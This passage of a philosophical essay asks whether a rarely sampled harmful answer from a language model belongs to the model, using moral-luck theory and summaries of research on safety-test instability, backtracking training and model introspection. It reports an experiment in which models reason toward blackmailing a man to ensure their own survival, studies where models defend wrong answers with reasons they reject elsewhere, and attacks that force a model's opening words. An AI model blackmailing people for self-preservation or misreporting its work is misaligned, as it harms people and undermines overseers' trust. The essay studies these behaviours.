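One can also object that if a system leaves a 3% chance of harm, that risk is fully its own, even though the harm is uncommon. If a gun has a hundred chambers, three of them loaded, and a man points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger, nobody would say that a fatal shot was only 3% his.

Grading ownership by frequency also gives odd totals. If each harmful answer is the model's own to degree 0.03, the thirty we expect in a thousand runs add up to 0.9, less than one fully owned answer. Yet the probabilities the model computed made it almost certain that a couple of dozen or so would appear.

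The objection is right about the chance itself. The model had the same 3% chance of giving the harmful answer in the 970 runs that ended well, so the people who got the warning were using an equally risky system. But the shot is also the gunman's because he knew the odds and went ahead. The "Yes" would belong to the model in that way only if the 3% were something like the model's policy and not just a by-product of its training.

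In *The neurobiology of decision-making and responsibility*, Shadlen and Roskies (2012) argue that policies are central to human responsibility. They start from the fact that neurons are noisy. When an animal sees the same image three times, a neuron in its visual cortex might fire 10 times, then 6, then 17. Averaging over many neurons reduces this noise only by a factor of about three, because the neurons share some of their variation. Later stages of processing can't separate the noise from the signal, so it causes mistakes. Shadlen and Roskies disagree about whether the noise is undetermined or merely too complicated to trace, but they think this makes no difference to their main point.

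Their main example is a task in which a person or a monkey judges which way a field of moving dots is drifting. Certain neurons add up the evidence, and the decision comes when the total reaches a threshold. A higher threshold makes the decision slower and more accurate. In the standard mathematics of this process, with a steady drift and thresholds at equal distances on either side, doubling the threshold squares the odds of being right. Someone who was right 97% of the time would become right about 99.9% of the time, but would take a little over twice as long. Halving a sampler's temperature also squares the odds between two options, but takes no extra time.

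Because noise is unavoidable, Shadlen and Roskies argue, people have to adopt policies, such as how much speed to give up for accuracy, and moral assessment should look at those policies as well as at outcomes. They describe three doctors:

- Doctor A values speed over accuracy and makes a hasty, wrong diagnosis.
- Doctor B values accuracy, makes the right diagnosis and saves the patient.
- Doctor C also values accuracy, but takes so long that he fails to stop his patient's bleeding in time.

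Doctors B and C have the same policy, but C applied it where it didn't fit. Shadlen and Roskies think we would have no grounds for moral sanction if B had lost his patient through chance factors he could not control. They also consider Doctor A's possible excuse that noise gave her the preference for speed. They reply that medical training should give doctors policies that noise can't easily shift, though they would be more lenient if a drug had altered her threshold.

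They weren't writing about machines, but their account suggests it is better to ask whether a 3% chance of the "Yes" was acceptable in the circumstances than whether the "Yes" was typical. The chance plainly wasn't acceptable, given what was at stake and how easily someone could have reduced it.

It is less clear that the 3% was the model's policy. Shadlen and Roskies say that policies may be consciously accessible, open to voluntary change and indicative of character, and that we can blame people who fail to revise bad ones. The 3% may well indicate something like the model's character. But a model that gives a one-word answer can't adjust its own temperature, and because its weights don't change between conversations, it never learns that thirty people in a thousand got the wrong answer. A model that reasons before answering has more control, because it can check again for an interaction,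 which is a little like raising the threshold. The developer can measure the 3% and change it at any time, so the argument from policy applies much more easily to the developer than to the model.

### Slips and lapses

In *Out of Habit*, Amaya describes slips as mistakes in which a person acts with an intention but inadvertently does something else. One of his examples is writing the wrong year on a cheque in early January. Philosophers of action tend to concentrate on successes, but in *Agency and Mistakes* Amaya argues that mistakes can teach us a lot about what kind of agents we are. His doctoral dissertation, *Slips* (2012), was inspired by research on language, where psychologists have long used slips of the tongue to build models of how people produce speech.

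A mistake can be informative without being intended. Someone who writes the wrong year on a cheque nearly always writes last year's, out of habit. Similarly, the model's rare wrong answer to the medicine question is "Yes", not an unrelated word such as "lampshade". If a person's habits count as her own, so does the wrong year, though it doesn't express her judgment about what year it is. The "Yes" has a weaker connection to the model that produced it. Habit explains why last year's date was available to the writer and helps explain why she wrote it this time. The model's weights explain only why "Yes" was available, and the random draw explains why it was selected this time.

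Chandra Sripada uses errors of this sort to attack a popular theory of responsibility. According to the theory, a person can be responsible for an act only if the process that produced it responds to reasons, roughly in the sense that it would usually have led her to act differently if she had good reason to. Sripada (2019), in *The Fallibility Paradox*, imagines a woman named Fei who does 1,000 trials of the Stroop task, in which the name of a colour appears in ink of a different colour and the participant has to respond to one and ignore the other. She is deeply committed to doing her best, and she gets 996 trials right and four wrong. (Real participants typically go wrong on 5 to 10% of the trials in which word and ink conflict. Rewards improve their accuracy, but virtually nobody gets through a long experiment without an error.)

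Fei's psychological processes are extremely reliable on every trial, including the four that she gets wrong. Sripada argues that the theory therefore implies she is responsible for the four errors, even though she was powerless to avoid making a few. If her chance of error is 0.4% on each trial, her chance of making no errors in 1,000 trials is less than 2%.

A defender of the theory could say that a different process was at work on the four trials where Fei erred. Sripada replies that the only basis for separating those trials from the rest is that Fei's goals and values caused her correct responses and conflicted with her errors. A theorist who relies on that difference has adopted a rival account, on which people are responsible for what expresses their values.

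On the rival account, ownership doesn't depend on frequency. The treasurer's single theft was his own because he wanted the money. Fei's errors were not her own in that sense because nothing she cared about gave her a reason to make them, and that would still be true if she had made forty. If the model had learned something that counted in favour of taking the medicines together, the "Yes" expressed it and was more like the theft, even at 3%. If nothing it had learned supported the answer and the 3% was only a residue, the "Yes" was more like Fei's errors.

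People sometimes deserve blame for lapses they never intended. *Vigilance and Control* uses psychological research on cognitive control to separate culpable from non-culpable cases of unwittingly failing to do something, and explains the difference by standards of vigilance that people agree to meet. On such an account, a pharmacist who forgets to check for a drug interaction may be to blame even though she cares about her customers, because her job calls for precautions against forgetting. She can write herself a checklist, but a simple chatbot needs the people who run it to provide that kind of safeguard.

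### Small chances in large numbers

Fei was almost sure to succeed on each trial and almost sure to fail on some trial. The same is true of a widely used model. If each answer has a probability *p* of being harmful and the draws are independent, the expected number of harmful answers in *n* queries is *np*, and the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n \approx 1 - e^{-np}$$

For a harmful answer with a probability of 1 in 100,000, this gives:

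| Number of queries | Expected harmful answers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

The model will give one harmful answer in 100,000 queries on average, but there is a 37% chance of none and a 26% chance of two or more. In a million queries, there will be between 4 and 16 about 96% of the time. A developer who tests the model on 1,000 queries will see none 99% of the time, and would need about 300,000 queries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

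Safety tests often run each prompt only once, which can mislead even when the harmful answer is far more common than this. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered every request twenty times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five seeds, for a total of 70,080 answers. Another language model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help.

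On average, about a quarter of the requests got different labels on different runs, ranging from 18% to 28% depending on the model. Changing only the seed produced many of these flips. At a temperature of 1, between 12.6% and 23.6% of requests got different labels across the five seeds. At temperature zero, when the sampler no longer draws at random, between 4.9% and 12% still did. Larsen attributes these remaining flips to small variations in hardware arithmetic and to the labelling model, which sometimes gave identical texts different labels. When he counted partial help as refusal, the average share of requests that flipped fell from 24.9% to 11.4%, so much of the instability was between refusing and partly helping.

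These are small models, and Larsen says larger ones may behave differently. His test would also miss many rarer failures. If a model gives full help 3% of the time and otherwise refuses, all five runs will be refusals about 86% of the time. A request that looks stable may therefore still occasionally get a dangerous answer.

Some of the unstable requests raise another problem for the distribution view. The requests Larsen classed as copyright-related were by far the least stable, while those about self-harm almost always got the same label. For one request for copyrighted material, twenty runs gave two refusals, eleven partial answers and seven full ones. None of these responses is clearly typical. A defender of the view could say that each was partly the model's own, but it seems more accurate to say that the model had no settled policy on the request and that the inconsistency was the model's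 own.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tried to predict harmful answers that are too rare to turn up in testing. Their method uses the elicitation probability of each query instead of waiting for the behaviour to happen. If the queries have elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the chance that sampling each of them once produces the behaviour at least once is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

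A few queries with unusually high values often account for much of this risk. Jones and colleagues found that the highest values grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. They took the ten highest values in a small test set, transformed them so that they should fall roughly on a straight line, and extended the line to much larger numbers of queries.

To test the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used several hundred queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among as many as 90,000. Most of the experiments used the probability of a specific harmful text as a stand-in for useful instructions, because it took less computation to measure. When they predicted from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across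 all sizes tested, forecasts of the highest probability were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped curve. Forecasts that are too low give developers false reassurance. The method also assumes that the test queries resemble the ones people will actually send, which is hard to ensure.

### Judging the choice of die or the roll

If a model gives ten harmful answers in a million, those ten come from the same distribution as the rest, but people are unlikely to treat them the same way. Psychologists and economists have tested how people respond when chance affects the outcome of what someone tries to do.

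In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009), one player divided $10 with another by choosing one of three dice and rolling it. The first die gave the roller all the money on four of its six faces, an even split on one and nothing on the other. The second usually gave an even split, and the third usually gave everything to the other player. The choice of die therefore showed what the roller was trying to do, but any die could produce any result. The other player could then add up to $9 to the roller's money or take up to $9 away, at no cost to himself. He had to decide in advance what to do for each of the nine combinations of die and result.

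Among the thirty pairs of players in this version, eleven responders reacted only to the result, fourteen reacted to both the result and the choice of die, five gave the same response every time, and nobody reacted to the choice of die alone. A selfish result cost the roller an average of $4.29 compared with an even split, while choosing the selfish die cost her $1.47 compared with choosing the fair one.

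In a second version, the roller had to use a die that made all three results equally likely. Responders still gave her $2.17 less after a selfish result than after an even split, presumably to even out the money. That accounts for about half of the $4.29. The remaining $2.12 appeared only when the roller had some control, which suggests that people punish bad luck more when the unlucky person could have influenced the odds. Cushman and colleagues suggest that this habit makes sense among people who meet repeatedly, because punishing someone for an accident may teach her to be more careful. The players were anonymous and met only once, so the habit served no such purpose there.

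A later study, *To Punish or to Leave*, adapted the game so that some responders chose whether to keep the same partner instead of rewarding or punishing her. Its hypothesis was that these choices would depend only on the partner's intentions, since intentions predict future behaviour better than accidents do. Someone deciding whether to keep using a medical chatbot has a similar reason to care more about the 3% than about the answer she happened to get.

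Philosophers have long debated whether the result *should* affect our judgment. In his classic essay "Moral Luck", Thomas Nagel observed that we think people shouldn't be judged for what they can't control, yet we blame a drunk driver who swerves onto the pavement and kills somebody much more than one who swerves onto an empty pavement. He thought that neither attitude was a mistake we could simply give up. Others reply that the two drivers are equally blameworthy, though the first is also responsible for a death.

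In "The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance" (1989), David Lewis asked why the law punishes attempted murder less than murder even when only luck separates them. He suggested that the law works like a disguised lottery. Everyone who makes the same attempt runs the same risk of the heavier penalty, and those whose victims die receive it. On this view, the two offenders are treated alike in one important respect, the risk they face, although one serves a much longer sentence. Lewis thought such a lottery might be just, which is a weaker claim than that the person who kills deserves worse.

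These positions lead to different judgements of two companies that run the same medical chatbot with the same settings and answer 100,000 questions each. If each answer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful, each company has a 37% chance of harming nobody. Suppose one company harms nobody and the other gives one patient a harmful answer. Someone who thinks luck in outcomes doesn't affect blame will blame both equally for running a system with those odds. Lewis's lottery would allow the law to penalise only the second, because both ran the same risk of a penalty. Even someone who blames them equally can hold that only the second company owes compensation, to the patient it injured.

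None of this makes a particular answer more or less attributable to the model. Both companies' models had the same distribution, so anything the harmful answer shows about one is also true of the other. Luck in outcomes affects accountability, but here the companies are best placed to be accountable, and the model is more like the die in the dice game than the player who chose it.

### Who answers for the odds

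The companies didn't control any individual draw, but on Sartorio's principle they can still be responsible for its result if they chose the settings and should have known the odds. Murray argues in *The Place of the Trace* that some kinds of negligence can only be explained by a similar step, which traces an outcome back to something the person controlled earlier. He is writing about people in general, but his argument fits an operator who chooses the settings and then leaves the sampler to run.

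The operator can sometimes greatly reduce the odds of a harmful answer. If the answer depends on a single token with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and one safe alternative has the remaining probability, halving the temperature squares the odds and reduces the probability to about 1 in 10 billion. The expected number of harmful answers in a million queries falls from ten to about 0.0001. This won't help if the harmful answer is the most likely one for some phrasing, since a lower temperature then makes it more common. Finding those phrasings and correcting the model's answers to them is the developer's job.

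Someone who makes many draws and keeps one can be responsible in a more direct way. At 3%, a user who repeats the medicine question 23 times has an even chance of getting at least one "Yes", and after 100 tries her chance is about 95%. Larsen looked at the cases in which a model had helped with a harmful request at least once, and estimated the median number of attempts needed to get such help at just two. If a user keeps asking until she gets the answer she wants, her persistence explains why she ended up with it much better than any one draw does. (Choosing a seed because of the answer it gives is a similar case.)

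An operator who serves a million people also makes a million draws, but it doesn't choose among them, and each person sees only one. It can roughly estimate how many will go wrong. If 1 in 100,000 answers is harmful, a test on 1,000 questions will find none 99% of the time, so an operator that points to a clean result hasn't shown that it was careful.

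## Can a model take up or disown a word that chance gave it?

A person who writes last year's date on a cheque can cross it out. Someone who blurts out a remark may decide, on hearing it, that she meant it after all. What people do after a slip affects whether we count it as theirs. The comparisons so far have mainly concerned what led up to the "Yes", so they leave open whether a model could make the word its own, or reject it, after the draw.

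Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of how something a person didn't choose can become her own. His 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" describes two addicts who can't help craving the same drug. One hates the craving and wants some other desire to move him, while the other is glad of it and would try to restore it if it weakened. Frankfurt thinks the willing addict has made the craving his own by wanting it to move him to act. He later argued that when a person identifies with her motives in this way, it doesn't matter how the motives or the identification came about. If he is right, a desire that began as a random event in a person's brain could still be fully her own.

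People can also disown what happens in them. In "Identification and Externality", Frankfurt imagines a man who flies into a rage during a friendly conversation, throws dishes and books, and then says that the feelings came from nowhere and that he wasn't himself. Frankfurt notes that this may be a shabby excuse but thinks it is sometimes true. Such a disclaimer differs from a retraction like "I was wrong", in which the speaker takes back a statement but admits that she made it. If she says "I didn't mean to say that", she denies that the statement was ever hers.

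Frankfurt wrote about people, mostly about the desires that move them to act. His idea can extend to models because each drawn token becomes part of the input for every later step. After "Yes", a model might add that the two medicines act on different parts of the body, or it might write "sorry, no". Here, a model takes up a word if its later output builds on it, and disowns it if its later output treats it as an accident or as somebody else's. Both terms describe behaviour and leave open whether anything in the model endorses the word.

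In his 1975 paper "Free Agency", Gary Watson raised an objection to Frankfurt that is even more troublesome for models. He argued that a desire about one's desires is still only a desire, so it's unclear why it should represent the person any more than the craving does. A model's approval of its own "Yes" would likewise consist of more sampled tokens, so why should those count as the model's view if the first one didn't? The best reply is that the later tokens may depend much less on chance. If the model would withdraw the "Yes" in 999 runs out of 1,000, the withdrawal depends very little on the draws, even though the "Yes" depended heavily on one.

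### Tokens that decide the rest of an answer

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for single tokens that would change the final answer if replaced, which they call forking tokens. They tested GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on thirty questions from each of seven tasks. For each question, the model first wrote one answer by greedy decoding. At every token of that answer, the researchers took up to ten alternatives with a probability of at least 5% and generated thirty continuations from each. This took about a million tokens per question and let them estimate how probable each final answer was at each point in the text.

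One question asked about an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until the thirty-fourth token, where the model wrote "Mia" and went on to name Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967. After that, the model was almost certain to give Mia Sara as its final answer, and it also placed her in a film she wasn't in. In a physics question, the model's own equation gave the correct answer of 8.9, but the model wrote 9.8. At the first digit of the result, 9 had a probability of 54% and 8 had 29%. In an arithmetic problem, the most likely final answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket or wrote "by".

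The researchers found at least one such sharp change in 63% of the puzzles about joining the last letters of names, in 27% to 43% of the questions in the four mathematics and general-knowledge tasks, in 7% of the stories and in none of the coin-flip puzzles. They also estimated the chance of completing an answer without sampling a token that would drastically change the odds of the final answers, which averaged between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. *Forking Fast* (2026) builds on the same pattern of long stable stretches and sudden changes to find these points with less computation. It warns that with few samples, noise can look like a fork.

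Bigelow and colleagues compare a language model with a person who is telling a story and accidentally says that Billy woke up in a "hole" instead of a "hotel". The person is unlikely to change the story to match the slip, but a model might. The researchers suggest that people usually plan what they will say, while models decide as they go unless they can reason privately first. If a model continued the story from "hole", that would be weak evidence that it had made the word its own. It might have continued just as readily from "hotel", because it was only fitting its text to whatever was already there.

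### Defending a wrong first word

A model may even defend a word with reasons that it rejects when asked about them separately. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, put three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. The questions asked whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT was right on about 40% of the questions and GPT-4 on about 17%. (The correct answer was the same throughout each set, so a model with a habit of giving the other answer would do very badly.)

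Whenever ChatGPT or GPT-4 gave a wrong answer, it also gave a justification. GPT-4 claimed, for example, that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9,685. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9,677, GPT-4 answered that it doesn't. When asked about their own false claims separately, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

These runs used greedy decoding, so chance didn't pick the first word. The models made such mistakes about as often at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9, so a wrong opening seems to have the same effect whether it was the most likely token or an unlucky draw. Suppose the medical chatbot draws "Yes" and explains that the medicines act on different parts of the body. If in a fresh conversation the same model denies that they do, it produced the explanation to suit the word. Similarly, a school debater assigned a side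 by coin toss can argue well for a view she doesn't hold, and we may credit her with the arguments without taking the view to be hers.

Fit with the surrounding text may not fully explain why a model sticks to a word. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) gave a model a second chance to answer each question, and the model was more likely to keep its first answer if that answer was visible. The effect disappeared when the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. It then changed its mind 33.2% of the time with the answer shown, not significantly different from 31.3% with the answer hidden. This is a little like the way people stick to things because they have said them. But knowing who gave an answer is no evidence that it is right, and the study calls the bias irrational. A model that keeps its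 "Yes" for this reason is sticking to the word without having judged that the medicines are safe.

### Learning to go back

Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 admit a mistake and revise its answer in a few cases. They suggested training models on examples in which a wrong solution is followed by an apology and then the right solution. Asking the models to think step by step before answering cut the errors to zero on the senator questions and to 10% or less on the prime number questions. But in about 95% of the remaining errors, the reasoning included a claim that the model could recognise as false.

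Researchers have since trained models to recover from bad openings, mainly for safety. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used training examples in which an answer starts to comply with a harmful request and then turns into a refusal. After this training, attackers who forced the first words of the model's answer were less likely to get it to comply. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), Yiming Zhang and colleagues gave a model a special marker it could produce to discard what it had written and start again. The share of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B, a small open model, fell from 6.1% to 1.5%.

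A model trained to withdraw certain openings may still be disowning them, even though its developers decided which ones it should reject. People also learn from others when to apologise, and if Frankfurt is right, where an attitude came from doesn't settle whether it is one's own. A better test is whether the correction depends on what the word means in its context. A model that withdraws every "Yes" about medicines, even when the combination is safe, has only acquired a habit.

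Letting a word stand is a sign of endorsement only if the model would usually let it stand. Suppose that a model trained to recover in this way corrects nine out of ten wrong openings in the medicine example, so that the harmful answers fall from thirty in a thousand to three. Those three are not more the model's own just because it had an opportunity to correct them. Each took two unlikely events, a 3% draw and then a 10% failure to correct it, so the draws matter more to the result than before.

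### Sentences that come back

That requires looking at many continuations from the same point. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this with the written reasoning of four models in a test scenario where an AI agent can blackmail a man called Kyle over an affair. For each model, they collected twenty runs that ended in blackmail and generated a hundred new continuations from each sentence of the reasoning. They also measured each sentence's resilience, meaning how many times they had to resample to stop its content from reappearing later in the reasoning.

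In all four models, the least resilient sentences in the reasoning were declarations such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which look like endorsements in Frankfurt's sense because the writer states which motive comes first. Their content was gone after about one to four resamples, and its absence made almost no difference to whether the model chose blackmail. Macar and colleagues suggest that these declarations were closer to rationalisations than to causes. Sentences that laid out a plan for the blackmail had more influence and were harder to remove.

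When a model states its values, the statement may be an accident of sampling. To check whether the misleading consideration in the medicine example was also an accident, one could delete the sentence about pharmacies selling both medicines without a prescription and resample from that point. If the idea kept coming back, it would be hard to blame on one draw. But its return would be evidence about the model's character more than about its judgment, because a habit would also come back, even if the model had never judged the idea to be a good reason.

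The researchers also compared sentences that they inserted into the reasoning with sentences that the model itself produced when they resampled. In the blackmail scenario, sentences that the researchers had written or taken from another run had no effect on the next stretch of text 25% to 28% of the time, compared with 11% for resampled sentences with a similar meaning. Models seem more likely to ignore words that they would have been unlikely to write at that point. This matters for the next set of experiments, in which researchers put words into a model's answer and ask whether it meant them.

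### "Did you mean to say that?"

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first published in 2025). He gave several of the company's Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He filled in the answer himself with a random word, such as "bread", then asked the model whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The models typically replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

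A model could reach this verdict in two ways. It could estimate from the text how likely it would have been to say "bread", or it could check what it had been about to say. To tell these apart, Lindsey recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept and added it to the model's activity elsewhere, a method that *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* calls concept injection. He injected the pattern for "bread" before the inserted word, as if the model had already had bread in mind. The model was then more likely to accept the word as intended, and in one case it made up a reason why bread had occurred to it. Across fifty pairs of sentences and words, the models disowned the inserted word less often when the matching concept was injected before it. Injecting the concept after the word had no similar effect. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models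 in the test, showed the largest change.

The result suggests that some models compare a word with an earlier internal state that works like an intention. Lindsey cautions that the ability is unreliable. In a related test, even the best models noticed and named an injected concept only about 20% of the time. Lindsey also cautions that the set-up is unlike anything models meet in ordinary use, and that it doesn't reveal the mechanism, which may be shallow.

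G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found something similar by another method in Llama-3.1-70B, an open model. They paired a vague request, such as "Think of a food", with a specific one, such as "Describe haggis". When they began the answer to the vague request with words about haggis, the model usually reported that somebody else had written the opening, with a probability between 56% and 99% across five topics. When they replaced the model's stored record of the vague request with its record of the specific one, that probability fell below 1% in four topics and to 16% in the fifth. The method also worked in reverse. When the model had chosen its own food and written about it, the replacement made it report that the opening wasn't its own. The researchers could produce such false reports in all eight topics they tried, and the replacement worked even after the model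 had finished its answer.

This study also weakens Bigelow and colleagues' suggestion that models decide on an answer as they generate it. When G. and Lindsey sampled fifty answers to each vague request at a temperature of 1, the chat-trained model settled on the same topic much more often than the base version did. The chat-trained model seems to have largely committed to a topic before producing its first token. A chat model that has just read the question about the medicines may similarly lean heavily towards "No" before the sampler draws anything.

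### Whether a model can tell a drawn word from an inserted one

In these experiments, the researchers supplied the words that the models disowned, while in the medicine example the sampler draws the "Yes". The first case is like a forged sentence, which nobody would attribute to the person whose signature is under it, while the second is more like an unlucky remark, which we might well attribute to the person who made it.

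An ordinary language model, however, can't detect whether the sampler drew "Yes" or a researcher typed it. Everything it computes after the "Yes" depends on the weights and the text so far, which are the same in both cases, so it is equally likely to disown the word in either. Its verdict can therefore reflect only how well the word fits what it was disposed to say. Macar and colleagues' result is consistent with this, because the inserted sentences that the models ignored were very unlikely in that context.

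So the experiments apply to sampled words more directly than one might expect, provided that the words are about equally unlikely. Lindsey's inserted words were random, which made most of them far less probable than 3%. G. and Lindsey came closer to the medicine example in another part of their study, where they added a single token from the model's own distribution and measured how uncertain the next prediction became. They did this for likely and unlikely tokens. If a token has probability *p*, its surprise is $S = -\ln p$, and the entropy *H* is the average surprise over all the tokens the model might have drawn. The relative change in entropy from one token to the next was approximately

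$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a \cdot \frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

where *a* and *β* are constants that they fitted to the data. An unexpectedly surprising token makes the next prediction less certain. When the researchers strengthened the model's internal signal of surprise, the uncertainty rose too, so the signal seems to be part of the cause.

In the medicine example, the entropy before the draw is about 0.13. The surprise is 0.03 for "No" and 3.5 for "Yes", so the fraction in the formula is about −0.8 for "No" and 25 for "Yes". The linear relationship may not hold at a value as large as 25, but the direction is clear. The model's next prediction should be much less certain after "Yes" than after "No", which would make both a correction and other errors more likely.

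This reaction doesn't amount to disowning the word. The constant *a* was about the same when the base model read ordinary web pages, so the reaction seems to be a response to unexpected text in general. It also seems not to affect the model's judgment of whether an opening was its own. When G. and Lindsey used only the part of their replacement that concerned surprise and entropy, the judgment stayed the same, and the remaining part reproduced the whole effect. Whether a model would disown a word that was merely unlikely, such as a "Yes" with a 3% probability, hasn't been tested.

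### Replications and doubts

Other researchers have repeated Lindsey's test of whether a model notices an injected concept. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced the result in an open model, Qwen-32B, and found that the relevant information appeared in the middle layers and faded in the last ones, so a model's answers may understate what it detects. The effect also depended on the prompt. A document about introspection helped Qwen-32B, but a similar one lowered Llama-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

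Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, also replicated the finding in large open models, but they concluded that the models could tell that something unusual had happened without reliably identifying it. When asked to name the concept, the models often made up a common, concrete one. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect the injections and asks what kind of detection this is. The model might represent the state as its own, or it might only detect an irregularity and report it, as a person might report a noise.

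A model could detect that a word is out of place without disowning it, as a spell-checker does. Lindsey's experiment with inserted words, and G. and Lindsey's replacements, are harder to explain as this kind of detection, because the verdict changed when the earlier state matched the specific word or topic. A general detector of odd words would have no reason to stop flagging "haggis" in particular. But a comparison between two stored patterns could also produce these results, without needing any idea of a self.

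The most relevant evidence from newer models comes from Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They started with 1,527 trivial choices, such as indie or blockbuster games, and for each model kept only those on which it gave the same answer to seven wordings of the question. They then inserted text favouring the opposite choice into the model's reasoning, the opening of its answer, or an earlier turn of the conversation. Afterwards, they asked the model whether any of the text was not its own and checked which choice it ended up with.

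Claude Opus 4.5 disowned between 9% and 35% of the opposing insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned text that the researchers had left alone. But disowning the text and abandoning its view often came apart:

| Where the researchers put the text | Disowned the text but kept its view | Claimed the text but went back to its usual view |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of the answer | 28% | 12% |
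| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |

In the right-hand column, the model behaved like a person who retracts a statement and admits that she made it. The middle column is stranger because the model denied writing the opening but followed it anyway. Across all the models, how well they detected insertions had almost no correlation with how often they went back to their usual view. A foreign writing style seemed to affect mainly whether a model disowned the text, while an opposing preference seemed to affect mainly whether it changed course.

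Models also rarely disown text without being asked. In a separate test, the researchers had models continue a conversation in which one turn had been replaced. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on the replacement, and they seldom did. In a third test, which used records of programming work, some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim a run as their own if it had succeeded. A model with this bias might claim the "No" and disown the "Yes" just because the "No" was right.

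### Is there a standpoint?

Keshet holds that models have no unified perspective from which they could endorse or disown an output, and that each output comes from a computation that involves no reference to itself. The second claim now looks too strong, because when Llama-3.1-70B judges whether an opening was its own, it uses a state it formed earlier, while reading the request.

Models also appear to treat their own text differently from other text. G. and Lindsey had five chat models read answers to the same twenty prompts, and each model's predictions were most certain when it read its own answers. The effect was absent in a base model and in chat models of about two billion weights, and it grew with model size. In OLMo-3, an open model released at several stages of training, the effect appeared only after the first stage. Keshet's description of models as predictors of human text fits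 base models better than the chat models that people use.

Some evidence suggests that a model lacks a unified standpoint. A person with a single standpoint would not usually deny having written something and then follow it. In Lindsey's work, the test with inserted words was most sensitive at a different depth in the network from the other tests, and G. and Lindsey found that the model's uncertainty and its explicit verdict depended on separate mechanisms. Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful programming work.

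Human standpoints are not perfectly unified either. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the pictures, and most participants didn't notice, an effect the researchers called choice blindness. Many explained why they had chosen a face that they had rejected. The participants had a standpoint but often failed to notice when someone had tampered with its results, so a model's mistakes about inserted words don't prove that it lacks one.

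Keshet gives a different example, a model that says in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, justifies breaking them in another, and cannot reconcile the two. Models differ a good deal in how consistent they are. Of 22 models that Wang and colleagues considered, only eight gave consistent answers to at least 327 of the 1,527 trivial choices. The other fourteen had too few settled preferences for the test, and it is hard to see what an unwanted word could conflict with in a model that has no settled view. When a model did have a settled view, it often returned to it. That is some evidence of a stance, though a preference for indie games is very different from a commitment to keeping promises.

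Keshet could accept all these results and reply that none of these states means anything to the model itself. The experiments can't settle that, and Lindsey says he isn't trying to show that models have human-like self-awareness. But attributability may require less than moral responsibility. If a system here can own its words, a "Yes" that it reliably withdraws in the next sentence, because the word conflicts with what it was about to say, is less its own than a "Yes" it lets stand.

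Defending the "Yes" does less to make it the model's own, because models defend wrong answers with reasons they reject in other conversations. The case would be stronger if the model gave the same reasons when asked about the medicines separately, and still gave them when told that the "Yes" came from another model. A model that passed both tests would have taken up the word on its merits, and on Frankfurt's view it would no longer matter that a random number had supplied the word.

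A one-word answer ends before the model can take up or disown the word. The model may well correct itself if the person asks "Are you sure?", and it was already disposed to do so, but the person has to think to ask.

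## Does fixing the seed make the output fully the model's own?

The person who got "Yes" can't tell whether asking again would bring the warning, because a new run brings new draws. Fixing the seed removes that uncertainty. Suppose an engineer runs the medicine question once with each seed from 1 to 1,000 and leaves the weights, the prompt and the temperature of 1 alone. Seed 1 makes the first number 0.42 and seed 2 makes it 0.98, as before. A good generator spreads the first numbers from different seeds evenly between 0 and 1, so about thirty of the thousand seeds give "Yes" and about 970 give "No". Running the question again with any of the thirty gives "Yes" again. (This assumes that reruns really do repeat.)

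### The case for yes

Once the engineer has fixed seed 2, only one answer can follow. Shabo's luck objection doesn't apply to this "Yes", because it concerns outcomes that the past leaves open and that have an objective probability between zero and one. If God returned the universe a thousand times to the moment before the answer, as in van Inwagen's story about Alice, the model would answer "Yes" every time, and the answer wouldn't look like a matter of chance to anyone watching.

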